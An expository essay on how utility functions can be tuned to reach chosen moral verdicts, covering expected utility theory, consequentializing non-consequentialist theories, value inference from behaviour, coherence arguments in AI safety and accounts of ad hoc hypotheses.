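# When a Utility Function Is Tuned to a Desired Moral Conclusion

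## Utility functions and the three ways to tune them

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use such functions to describe choices, and philosophers use them to state theories of what people ought to do. They are attractive in ethics because they turn a moral disagreement into a calculation, which involves scoring the possible outcomes and picking the act with the highest score. But somebody has to choose the scores, and a person who already knows which act they want to recommend can choose numbers that recommend it. It is then unclear what the calculation has added. A commenter on the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* gave the extreme case, a function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent wants to do and 0 to everything else. We learn nothing from this function because it fits any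 agent.

Here, an outcome is everything that would be the case if someone performed an act. It may include the act itself, so "the money reached the hospital" and "the money reached the hospital because I lied" can be different outcomes. A verdict is a judgment that a particular act is required, permitted or wrong. A parameter is a number or clause in the utility function that its designer can set, such as the weight given to health relative to education. Tuning means changing the parameters, the form of the function or the description of the outcomes until the function gives the desired verdict.

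### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Much of the technical theory of utility goes back to a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They worked with preferences over gambles because a ranking of outcomes alone holds too little information for most of the arithmetic people want to do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. A fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the numbers record only an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10 because the order stays the same. The second gamble then averages 5 and comes out ahead.

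Choices between gambles and sure things supply the missing information about how far apart the options are. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and vary the odds until they like the lottery and Bangkok equally. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up their utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The two scales carry the same information, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

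Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if they rank p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, they rank p at least as high as r.
- Continuity: if q lies between a better p and a worse r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
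- Independence: if they prefer p to q, they still prefer p after someone mixes both with the same chance of a third lottery.

For such a person there is a function u on outcomes such that they prefer one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery p is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

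The function u is unique up to scale and zero point, so any other function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where a is positive. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves that u exists and is unique in this sense. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the mathematics is secure. The axioms are more open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the idea that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

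Accepting all four axioms doesn't settle which preferences to have. Hume held that someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger need not be irrational, and a person with that preference can satisfy every axiom. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares the axioms to logic. A person can use logic to find that two of their beliefs conflict, but needs evidence to work out what is reasonable to believe. Likewise, preferences can be consistent without being reasonable.

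Anyone who builds a von Neumann–Morgenstern function fits it to existing preferences. If a desired verdict is among those preferences, the function will reproduce it, but that is no evidence that the verdict is right. Building the function can still reveal that some preferences are inconsistent. For example, the traveller who put Bangkok at 3/4 has to prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If they would rather have the coin toss, they have to give up one of their preferences.

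The theorem also gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people may share every preference about the three cities, even though one is thrilled with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. A moral theory that adds up utility across people therefore needs a common scale for their utilities, and whoever builds the theory has to get that scale from something other than the theorem.

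### Weights, form and description

Suppose a foundation can fund one of three projects and scores each on two goods, health and schooling. Project A scores 3 on health and 1 on schooling, B scores 1 and 2, and C scores 1.5 and 1.2. The simplest utility function here is a weighted sum. Give health a weight w between 0 and 1 and schooling the remaining 1 − w, and the totals are:

- A: 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w
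- B: 1w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w
- C: 1.5w + 1.2(1 − w) = 1.2 + 0.3w

A beats B when w is greater than 1/3 and loses to B when w is less. At 1/3 they tie at about 1.67, while C scores 1.3. C doesn't win at any weight because the average of A and B, which is 2 on health and 1.5 on schooling, is higher than C on both goods. Every choice of weights therefore puts that average above C, so at least one of A and B must score above C.

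A director who favours A or B can therefore put it first by changing one number, but a director who favours C has to change something else. The director could rank each project by its lower score, which gives A and B 1 each and C 1.2, so C wins. The director could also add local control to the description of the outcomes, if C is the only project that local people would run. With equal weights C trails A by 0.65, so any bonus for local control above 0.65 puts C first.

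| Function | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, health 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.38 | A |
| Weighted sum, health 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.26 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | C |
| Equal weights, bonus of 1 for local control | 2 | 1.5 | 2.35 | C |

People can tune a utility function in three ways, by changing its weights, its form, or its description of outcomes. All three are familiar to statisticians who build composite indicators, which combine several measurements into one score for ranking countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that people may misuse a composite indicator to support a policy they want if its construction is opaque or lacks sound principles.

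According to the handbook, weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, even when they are equal. The choice of measurements can also hide a weight. If the foundation measures schooling by literacy, attendance and exam results, measures health in only one way, and gives all four measurements the same weight, health gets a quarter of the total weight. B now wins, provided the three schooling measures agree with each other. Units have a similar effect. A common practice is to rescale each good so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With a weight of 0.4 on health, A beats B by 1.8 to 1.6 on the original scores but loses by 0.4 to 0.6 on the rescaled ones.

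The form of the function determines how far a surplus of one good can make up for a shortage of another. In a weighted sum, the rate of exchange is constant. A geometric index raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a low score reduces the total more. With a weight of 0.35 on health, A wins the weighted sum by 1.70 to 1.65, but B wins the geometric version by 1.57 to 1.47. Ranking each option by its lower score allows no compensation. That rule gets C funded, but someone might also sincerely believe that no amount of health makes up for poor schooling, which is the position the rule expresses. The rule requires a common scale for the two goods. If all the schooling scores were doubled, as a change of units might do, A would win under the same rule.

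None of these functions conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which govern how utilities combine with probabilities but don't specify how health and schooling combine into utility. A director who maximized the expected value of the lower score would satisfy all four axioms.

Redescribing the outcomes gives a designer the most freedom. Buchak explains the difficulty with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, which bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which transitivity forbids. The circle disappears if staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and for Maurice it plainly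 is. But if every outcome includes a note of what the person turned down, no outcome appears in two choices, and no set of choices can be inconsistent. Expected utility theory is then "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase.

Fairness raises the same problem. A parent may be indifferent between giving a car to a son and giving it to a daughter, yet prefer to toss a coin for it. Independence rules this out because it requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either one. *VNM expected utility theory* considers redescribing the prizes as "car awarded by a coin toss", which makes them slightly better than the car alone, but concedes that this conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the agent does not care where the probabilities come from.

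Most philosophers accept some limit on redescription, but they disagree about which. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, so the foundation's director could include local control in the description only if there is reason to care who runs a project. Dreier would count them as different if the agent actually prefers one, so it is enough that the director cares who runs it, and a director set on funding C may well care. Whether any such limit would stop a determined designer is a separate question, and it affects the larger project of rewriting whole moral theories as rankings of outcomes.

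### Post hoc and ad hoc

Imagine that the director saw A come first under equal weights and only then brought in the bonus for local control. The change is post hoc, meaning that the director made it after learning which verdict it would support. That is a fact about timing and implies no fault. To call the change ad hoc is to make an accusation, that the director adopted it only to secure a verdict or escape a problem. (Philosophers dispute the exact definition.)

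The bonus looks ad hoc if the director set it at 0.7 because the gap was 0.65, and if the foundation has never cared who runs the other projects it funds. It looks much better if the foundation has favoured local control in a dozen earlier grants and the director had forgotten to score it. The timing is the same in both cases, but only in the second does the bonus have independent support, meaning a reason to accept the feature other than the verdict it was added to produce.

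Choosing the weights early doesn't guarantee a good choice either. A director who picked the weight on health at random before seeing any projects could not have fitted it to a favourite, but would have given nobody a reason to accept it. According to the European Commission's handbook, designers should state their objectives at the outset and deal openly with questions of method before they build an index. It also states that the lack of an objective way to set weights does not by itself invalidate the result, so long as the whole process is transparent. These precautions make it harder to fit an index to a conclusion unnoticed, but they can't show that the weights are right, because where a function came from is a separate question from whether anyone should accept it.

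An example from decision theory is the Impartiality axiom in Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory. Jeffrey wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it", and reasoned backwards, justifying the axiom by the plausibility of the theorem that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an argument for the axiom that does not depend on the theorem. Suppose two propositions cannot both be true and are equally desirable. Suppose also that "the first or R" is exactly as desirable as "the second or R", where R is a more desirable proposition incompatible with both. The two propositions must then be equally probable, since otherwise one of the combinations would offer a better chance of R. If they are equally probable, replacing R with another proposition of the same kind should make no difference, which is what Impartiality requires. A reader can assess this argument without knowing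 why Jeffrey wanted the axiom. It is more controversial whether the plausibility of the theorem should also count in the axiom's favour.

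## Whether some utility function fits every set of verdicts

The foundation's director wanted a single verdict, whereas a moral theory gives verdicts on every choice anyone might face. Many theories reach theirs without ranking outcomes. A follower of Kant, for example, may hold that lying is wrong whatever comes of it. Philosophers can often build a ranking of outcomes that reproduces such a theory's verdicts, which they call consequentializing. The name comes from consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. If the method worked for every theory, a person could present any moral view as a matter of maximizing utility.

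### Writing the act into the outcome

In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier described the basic method, which is to take the features of an act that are relevant under the theory and "build them into the consequences" (quoted in Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*).

Suppose Abe has promised to help a neighbour on Saturday, which would do 10 units of good, and a stranger then asks for help that would do 12. A function that counts only these benefits tells Abe to break the promise. A theory on which promises matter in themselves may disagree, and we can consequentialize it as follows:

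1. Find the feature of the act that makes it wrong on this theory. Here it is the breaking of a promise.
2. Add that feature to the description of the outcome, which becomes "the stranger gets help and Abe has broken a promise".
3. Choose a weight that gives the theory's verdict. With a penalty of 5 for a broken promise, helping the stranger scores 12 − 5 = 7, and keeping the promise scores 10.

Any penalty above 2 would work. If the theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, Dreier gives broken promises lexical priority, meaning we compare outcomes first by their broken promises and then by their benefits only to settle ties.

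Counting a broken promise among the consequences of breaking it may seem odd, and Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* compares two defences of doing so. Oldenquist argued in 1966 that we can describe almost any act as the effect of an earlier one, so that lying is an effect of speaking in a certain way. Baumann objects that this comes close to redefining the word "consequence". Dreier argues that my having told a lie is a non-causal consequence of my lying, because it is part of what would be the case if I lied.

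The recipe can conflict with common sense when breaking one promise would prevent others from being broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. By common sense, Abe should keep his promise. But with a penalty of 5 for each broken promise, the penalties total 5 if he breaks it and 10 if he keeps it. A higher penalty doesn't help, because at 50 the totals are 50 and 100.

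Giving Abe's promise a higher weight than the others doesn't help either. Let a, b and c be the penalties for promises broken by Abe, Bert and Carl. If Abe should keep his promise even though the other two will break theirs, a has to be greater than b + c. Bert should also keep his promise if he faces the same choice, so b has to be greater than a + c. Adding the two inequalities gives a + b > a + b + 2c, which is impossible if c is positive.

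Amartya Sen's solution, from the early 1980s, is to let each agent rank outcomes differently. Abe's ranking might subtract 15 points for a promise he breaks and 5 for a promise anyone else breaks, while Bert's ranking subtracts the larger amount for Bert's own broken promises. If Abe can prevent two other people from breaking promises only by breaking his own, breaking it subtracts 15 points and keeping it subtracts 10, so keeping it ranks higher. The same holds for Bert in that position. If Abe could prevent four broken promises instead of two, the totals would be 15 and 20, and breaking his promise would rank higher. A rule without exceptions therefore still needs lexical priority for the agent's own promises. An outcome can rank high in Abe's ranking without being good for Abe, who may lose money by keeping his word.

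The same difficulty arises within a single life. Suppose Abe can avoid breaking two promises next month only by breaking one today. All three promises are Abe's, so Abe's ranking favours breaking one today, and a theory that forbids this needs a ranking that also changes over time. A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* objects that a strict ban on lying would need a new ranking for almost every moment. Another commenter proposes a fixed function that assigns minus infinity to any history in which the agent ever lies. One lie is then as bad as three, so the agent gains nothing by lying today to prevent two later lies. But if the agent cannot avoid lying at some point, every option scores minus infinity and the function no longer distinguishes between them.

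### A ranking for any theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a more general method the Footian Procedure, which doesn't require finding the right feature or weight. We take the theory's verdicts and rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. We can do this by giving permissible acts 1 and the rest 0. Dreier uses the name "Extensional Equivalence Thesis" for the claim that something like this always works, so that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act in every possible world.

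The numbers become harder to choose if some permissible acts are better than others. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, lists five options for Brutus. Murdering Caesar and doing nothing are each forbidden and get 0. Imprisoning Caesar and forcing him to resign are each permissible and get 1. Asking him kindly to resign goes beyond what duty requires and gets 2. If Brutus has to choose the highest number, he has to ask kindly, even though the theory leaves him free not to. We can preserve the verdicts by allowing any act that scores at least 1, which changes the rule for choosing, or by giving all three permissible acts the same number, which loses the information that one of them is better.

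Brown tests the thesis with a formal model. A choice consists of an agent and a finite set of possible worlds, one for each available act, and a theory picks out the worlds that the agent may bring about. The theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all worlds on which, in every choice, the permissible worlds are the ones at the top. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

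- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same set of worlds, the same ones are permissible for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is not in one choice, then y is impermissible in every other choice that includes x.

Several familiar moral theories give verdicts that no utility function fits. One permits any act that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If an agent can produce 80, 100 or 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the agent may choose 100 or 120 but not 80. If the options are 60, 80 and 100, the threshold is 80, so the agent may choose 80 or 100. The first set of verdicts requires ranking the world with 100 units above the world with 80, but the second requires ranking them equally, so no single ranking fits both.

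Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism fails for a similar reason. It permits an act that does the most good overall, and also an act that does the most good for everyone except the agent, so people may make sacrifices even when this reduces the total good. Suppose three options give the agent and one other person (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agent may choose (1, 1) or (0, 1) but not (1, 0). If (1, 1) is unavailable, the other two are both permissible because they have the same total. So (0, 1) has to rank above (1, 0) when (1, 1) is available and level with it when (1, 1) is not.

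Theories like the one about Abe's promise violate agent neutrality, and Brown doesn't accept Sen's agent-relative rankings, which compare pairs of a world and an agent, as a repair. No verdict depends on how one world for Abe compares with another world for Bert, because neither of them ever chooses between those two pairs. We can therefore change such comparisons freely, so if one ranking fits the verdicts, many do. Brown takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one thing everyone ought to maximize, and having many fitting rankings contradicts this. But Brown still grants that fitting rankings exist, and someone who only wants a function that delivers certain verdicts has no reason to mind that there are several.

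A similar approach avoids dominance. If the ranking can vary with the set of options, the world with 100 units can rank above the world with 80 in one choice and equal to it in another. Brown again objects that too many rankings would fit. Brown also admits that agent neutrality might have no force if we considered only realistic choices, since you may never be able to bring about the same worlds I could. The conditions therefore limit a designer only if the same outcome can appear in different choices and must keep its rank.

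### Dilemmas and absolute prohibitions

Moral dilemmas are harder to fit. If rights are absolute and an agent can't avoid violating either a brother's rights or a sister's, every available act is wrong. But among any finite number of acts, at least one has the highest utility, so a utility function always makes at least one act permissible.

Peterson offers two replies on behalf of consequentialism. If the ranking is cyclic, A's outcome can be better than B's, B's better than C's, and C's better than A's. Each act then has a better alternative, so all three are wrong. If the ranking is incomplete, some outcomes are neither better nor worse than others, nor exactly as good, so there may be no act whose outcome is at least as good as every alternative's.

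Brown's definition of a ranking requires transitivity, which rules out cycles, and Brown argues separately against the incomplete version. Suppose no sight in Britain is more impressive than Salisbury Cathedral, although we cannot compare it with Stonehenge. A guide who promised to show us one of the most impressive sights and took us to Salisbury has kept the promise. Similarly, if no alternative is better than an act, that act is among the best, and Brown thinks any consequentialist has to permit it. Dreier instead denies that theories with dilemmas are plausible, which protects the thesis by narrowing the range of theories it covers.

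Even if Peterson is right about consequentialism, a utility function can't produce a cyclic ranking, because no three numbers satisfy a > b > c > a, or a ranking with incomparable options, because any two numbers can be compared. A cycle also needs at least three options, so it can't represent the choice between the brother and the sister. As long as the rule is to choose the highest number, no utility function fits a theory that includes dilemmas.

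Absolute prohibitions raise a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a good act scores 2, a slightly less good one scores 1, and a murder scores −1,000,000. The better act has higher expected utility even if it carries a risk of murder just under one in a million. Peterson points out that Robert Nozick objected to imposing even a slight probability of a rights violation, and no finite penalty captures this. An infinite penalty makes every act with any chance of murder equally bad, whether the chance is one in a million or 99%. Peterson gives up the continuity axiom and describes an outcome's value by a list of numbers, compared in order. This represents the theory, but it no longer gives each outcome a single number.

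### Stretching other principles

Peterson defends a version of what he calls the asymmetry argument for consequentialism. According to this argument, consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, but theories based on rights, duties or virtues can't account for the fundamental importance of consequences. But defenders of those theories can use the same method.

Baumann describes how Douglas Portmore does this for Kant. On one reading, Kant's principle is that an act is permissible if and only if it treats humanity as an end in itself and never simply as a means. To Kantianize another theory, we say that whatever the theory treats as relevant determines whether an act treats humanity as an end. A utilitarian would claim that we treat humanity as an end if and only if we give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximizing total utility, so the resulting theory keeps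 Kant's principle but gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example using divine commands. If acts are right because they accord with God's will, and God wills each of us to maximize happiness, the verdicts again match those of utilitarianism. More generally, if one theory holds that acts are right because they are F, and another that they are right because they are G, a defender of the first can adopt all the verdicts of the second by adding that an act is F if and only if it is G.

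Paul Hurley would instead rank acts directly, in the order in which the utilitarian ranks their outcomes. Benjamin Sachs would turn the verdicts into a list of commandments, so that if killing Jones is wrong, the list includes "don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan compares a list like this to a shopping list, and Baumann agrees that it hardly looks like a moral theory.

Baumann suggests generalizing the list with W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. A duty to keep promises can then stay on the list if another duty outweighs it whenever breaking a promise would maximize utility. Someone has to set the weights of these duties, which leaves as much room for tuning as setting the weights in a utility function.

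Some principles can't be made to fit every set of verdicts. Baumann's counterexample is the principle that acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, where the theory specifies who those people are. This principle can't give the same verdicts as utilitarianism, which sometimes requires a chosen person to suffer for the greater benefit of outsiders. "Treat humanity as an end" and "bring about the best outcome" are more flexible because they settle few particular cases until someone interprets them. Vague principles in general therefore have this flexibility, and expressing one as a utility function doesn't remove it.

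### Redescribing what people choose

A designer has the same freedom when fitting a function to a person's choices. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function on A, B and C fits these choices. But we can describe each option together with what else was available, which gives six outcomes, such as "A when B was on offer" and "B when A was on offer". Each outcome occurs in only one choice, so a function that assigns 1 to the three the person picked and 0 to the other three fits all the choices. If the person had made the opposite choices, we could have fitted those by swapping the numbers.

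Some choices do call for such a description. In a 1993 paper, Sen described a dinner guest who doesn't want to take the last apple, and so would take one from a basket of two but none from a basket of one. If the outcomes are just "an apple" and "no apple", the guest seems to prefer each to the other. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the person's aims or values.

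The guest's description passes the rationality test in Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) because it is rational to care about good manners. Maurice turns down Rome to stay at home, but he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, to avoid being a coward. The test for him is whether it is rational to care which trip he turned down. If it isn't, "staying at home" is a single outcome, his preferences are circular, and he has to change one of them.

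A drawback of Broome's limit is that someone has to decide which preferences are rational, and the axioms don't settle that. Two people who disagree about whether cowardice matters may also disagree about whether Maurice is inconsistent. Each can accept the transitivity axiom and accuse the other of misapplying it.

Detailed descriptions also create comparisons that nobody can test. Completeness requires Maurice to rank staying at home after turning down Rome against staying at home after turning down mountaineering. He can never choose between those two outcomes, because offering him the choice would change what he had turned down. Whoever builds the function can therefore rank them however they like without contradicting anything he does.

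### Inferring values from behaviour

So far we have assumed that people choose what they value most. They sometimes make mistakes, and allowing for this gives a designer even more freedom in choosing a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied programs that use a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score that the person is trying to maximize. They call the person's complete pattern of behaviour a policy. A planner is a rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors.

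Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation wouldn't help. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. They also describe three trivial explanations that fit any person at all:

- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
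- The person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the option with the lowest reward.
- The person values nothing and simply behaves that way.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three trivial pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives back the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The trivial pairs need only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations.

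We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of values from its opposite. Given a sensible account of someone who wants to be healthy but often gives in to temptation, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before choosing. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short, but it implies that the person wants to be ill.

These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, and one could invent a language in which they aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the trivial ones. They argue that it would have to record many details of human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the explanation would have to cover why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The point about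 reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what someone wants.

If every reward function remains possible, then whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest loss possible. People nevertheless make reasonable guesses about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. Someone can also tune a utility function by choosing these assumptions. For example, a minister can call citizens' spending a bias if the minister wants them to value saving, or a rational choice if the minister wants them to value consumption.

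### The debate over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often made another argument for giving utility functions more authority. They claim that an agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

Suppose Maurice has a ticket for the mountaineering trip. He pays £10 to swap it for Rome, £10 more to stay at home, and another £10 to go mountaineering after all. He ends up with the trip he started with and £30 less, so he would have been better off refusing every trade.

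Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that any theorem supports the general claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't establish that every agent that violates one of its axioms will follow a dominated strategy.

Completeness shows the gap most clearly. Imagine someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music, and who still can't if the law job pays £1,000 less. They might swap the law job for music, then swap music for the lower-paid law job, and end up £1,000 worse off. They can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down, but their preferences remain incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

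*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes a different objection, from Rohin Shah. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so we can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that its behaviour maximizes one. A weathervane, for instance, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to turning with the wind and 0 to anything else, but we wouldn't expect it to resist being taken down.

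In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She replies to Shah that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect movement towards such behaviour. The *Comment* accepts Shah's reasoning as sound but proposes comparing the lengths of descriptions. A utility function that merely copies the behaviour takes longer to describe than the behaviour itself, whereas a real goal should give a shorter account of many different actions.

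This helps us recognize a list of actions disguised as a goal. A function that gives 1 to winning at chess describes a strong player's moves far more briefly than a list of the moves in every position. But comparing lengths doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a player who wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for losing makes the same moves, and that description is almost as short.

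### What follows from a fit

We learn more from finding a fitting utility function if the same outcomes recur across choices. If a theory's verdicts fit a single ranking of worlds, the theory contains no dilemmas, treats agents alike, and doesn't reverse its ranking of two worlds when a third becomes available. If the description of each outcome includes the agent and all the options, no outcome recurs, and we can assign 1 to the permissible options and 0 to the rest separately in each choice. A fit then shows only that every choice has at least one permissible option.

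Finding a utility function that fits a set of verdicts doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because the Footian Procedure starts from the verdicts and would have produced a function for the opposite ones just as easily. Anyone who doubts that Abe should keep his promise will also doubt the ranking that puts the broken promise at the bottom. This is part of why critics call the resulting theories gimmicks. Whether that charge is fair depends on what else supports the ranking.

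Philosophers disagree about whether two theories with the same verdicts are different theories. Dreier thinks they are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He suspects that our idea of a good outcome isn't substantial enough to separate from our idea of what to choose. Portmore replies that moral theories also explain why acts are right, and that two theories can give the same verdicts but different explanations.

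Baumann supports Portmore with an example from Frances Kamm, who holds that harming people is prohibited because they are inviolable. A person is inviolable if it is impermissible to violate them, and they keep this status even when someone does. A consequentialized version of her view forbids the same acts by assigning a low value to outcomes that contain violations, but it explains the prohibition by the badness of an event instead of the status of a person. Dreier could respond by building the explanation into the outcome as well, but Baumann doubts that Kamm would recognize the result as her view.

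If Portmore is right, consequentializing a theory doesn't turn its supporters into consequentialists. Even if Dreier is right, the result gives no special support to consequentialism, since the same reasoning would make them all Kantians too.

Finally, verdicts about known outcomes don't determine verdicts about risky ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory to apply decision theory when people don't know what will happen. But if the theory only ranks outcomes from best to worst, anyone who uses the utility function to judge gambles needs a separate reason for how far apart it places those outcomes.

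## What makes an adjustment ad hoc

Critics who call a consequentialized theory a gimmick mean that nothing supports its ranking of outcomes except the verdicts its designer wanted. Scientists make a similar complaint when they call a hypothesis ad hoc, meaning that it was added to a theory to rescue it from an awkward result. Philosophers of science since Karl Popper have tried to work out what is wrong with such hypotheses. Most had physics in mind, but a philosopher who repairs a moral theory after a counterexample is in much the same position as a physicist who repairs a theory after an experiment.

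### The poisoned bread

Suppose we believe that all bread nourishes, and then learn that at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Smid, in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, compares several ways to repair the theory:

- Simple exclusion: all bread nourishes except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that month.
- Ergot: all bread nourishes unless it contains ergot, and the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit contained ergot.
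- Poison: all bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, and the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit contained one.
- Ergot as a poison: all bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, ergot is a poison, and the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit contained ergot.

Simple exclusion is a clear example of an ad hoc repair. Its exception is true, since the bread didn't nourish anyone, and any acceptable repair has to allow for that. But it doesn't explain why this bread was different. Blaming ergot, a fungus that grows on grain, identifies the difference, but someone who has never heard of ergot won't know why it matters. Blaming a poison explains why the bread did harm but not which poison was in it. The last repair identifies the poison and explains the harm.

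Smid bases a general definition on this example. A diagnosis explains how the problem arose, and a backing explanation gives the reason the proposed solution solves it. A solution is ad hoc if it lacks either one, provided it is reasonable to demand both. The proviso is needed because explanations have to stop somewhere. A historian can stop at "ergot is a poison", while a chemist may want to know what makes it poisonous. Smid has no theory of when such a demand is reasonable, and expects people who disagree about this to disagree about which solutions are ad hoc.

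Making a repair more general doesn't help if it explains nothing. Early set theorists assumed that every description picks out a set, until Bertrand Russell found that "the set of all sets that are not members of themselves" leads to a contradiction. We could keep the assumption and add "except where this leads to a contradiction". That would deal with every paradox of this kind, but it wouldn't explain why those sets don't exist. The moral rule "maximize utility, except where that seems wrong" would have the same flaw.

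### Testability, evidence and fit

Popper thought a hypothesis was ad hoc if we could test it only against the result that prompted it. His main example came from the late 19th century, when physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the earth's motion through it and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that objects contract in their direction of travel, by just enough to hide the effect.

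This contraction hypothesis turned out to be a counterexample to Popper's definition. It had a further consequence, which an experiment by Kennedy and Thorndike later refuted, and Schindler reports in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that Popper conceded it was independently testable. Yet Lorentz considered it ad hoc. Conversely, an untestable hypothesis may not be considered ad hoc. For example, Smid knows of nobody who calls string theory ad hoc on the grounds that we can't currently test it.

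Testable content is also easy to add. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, imagines someone who explains lightning by claiming that Zeus lights up the sky when he is angry. If they add that falling objects near the earth's surface accelerate at about 9.81 metres per second squared, their hypothesis gains new content that is testable and true, but it explains lightning no better than before.

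Jarrett Leplin proposed a longer definition in 1975. It requires, among other things, that the only evidence for the hypothesis is the result that prompted it, that the hypothesis has no use elsewhere, and that no other theory supports it. Many philosophers accept a simpler version, in which a hypothesis is ad hoc if there is no independent evidence for it.

The discovery of Neptune is a problem for the simpler version. In 1845 and 1846 John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and those irregularities were the only evidence for it. Leplin himself later pointed out that there is no sign astronomers considered the proposal ad hoc, even before anyone had seen the planet.

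A hypothesis can also have plenty of independent evidence, beyond the case that prompted it, and still be ad hoc. A parapsychologist who claims that psychic powers fade when sceptics are watching can cite every failed demonstration as further support. Someone who believes that God planted fossils to test our faith can do the same with each new fossil. Another difficulty is that Leplin's full definition requires the theory to face other, connected problems. Our theory of bread had only one problem, but simple exclusion was still an ad hoc answer to it.

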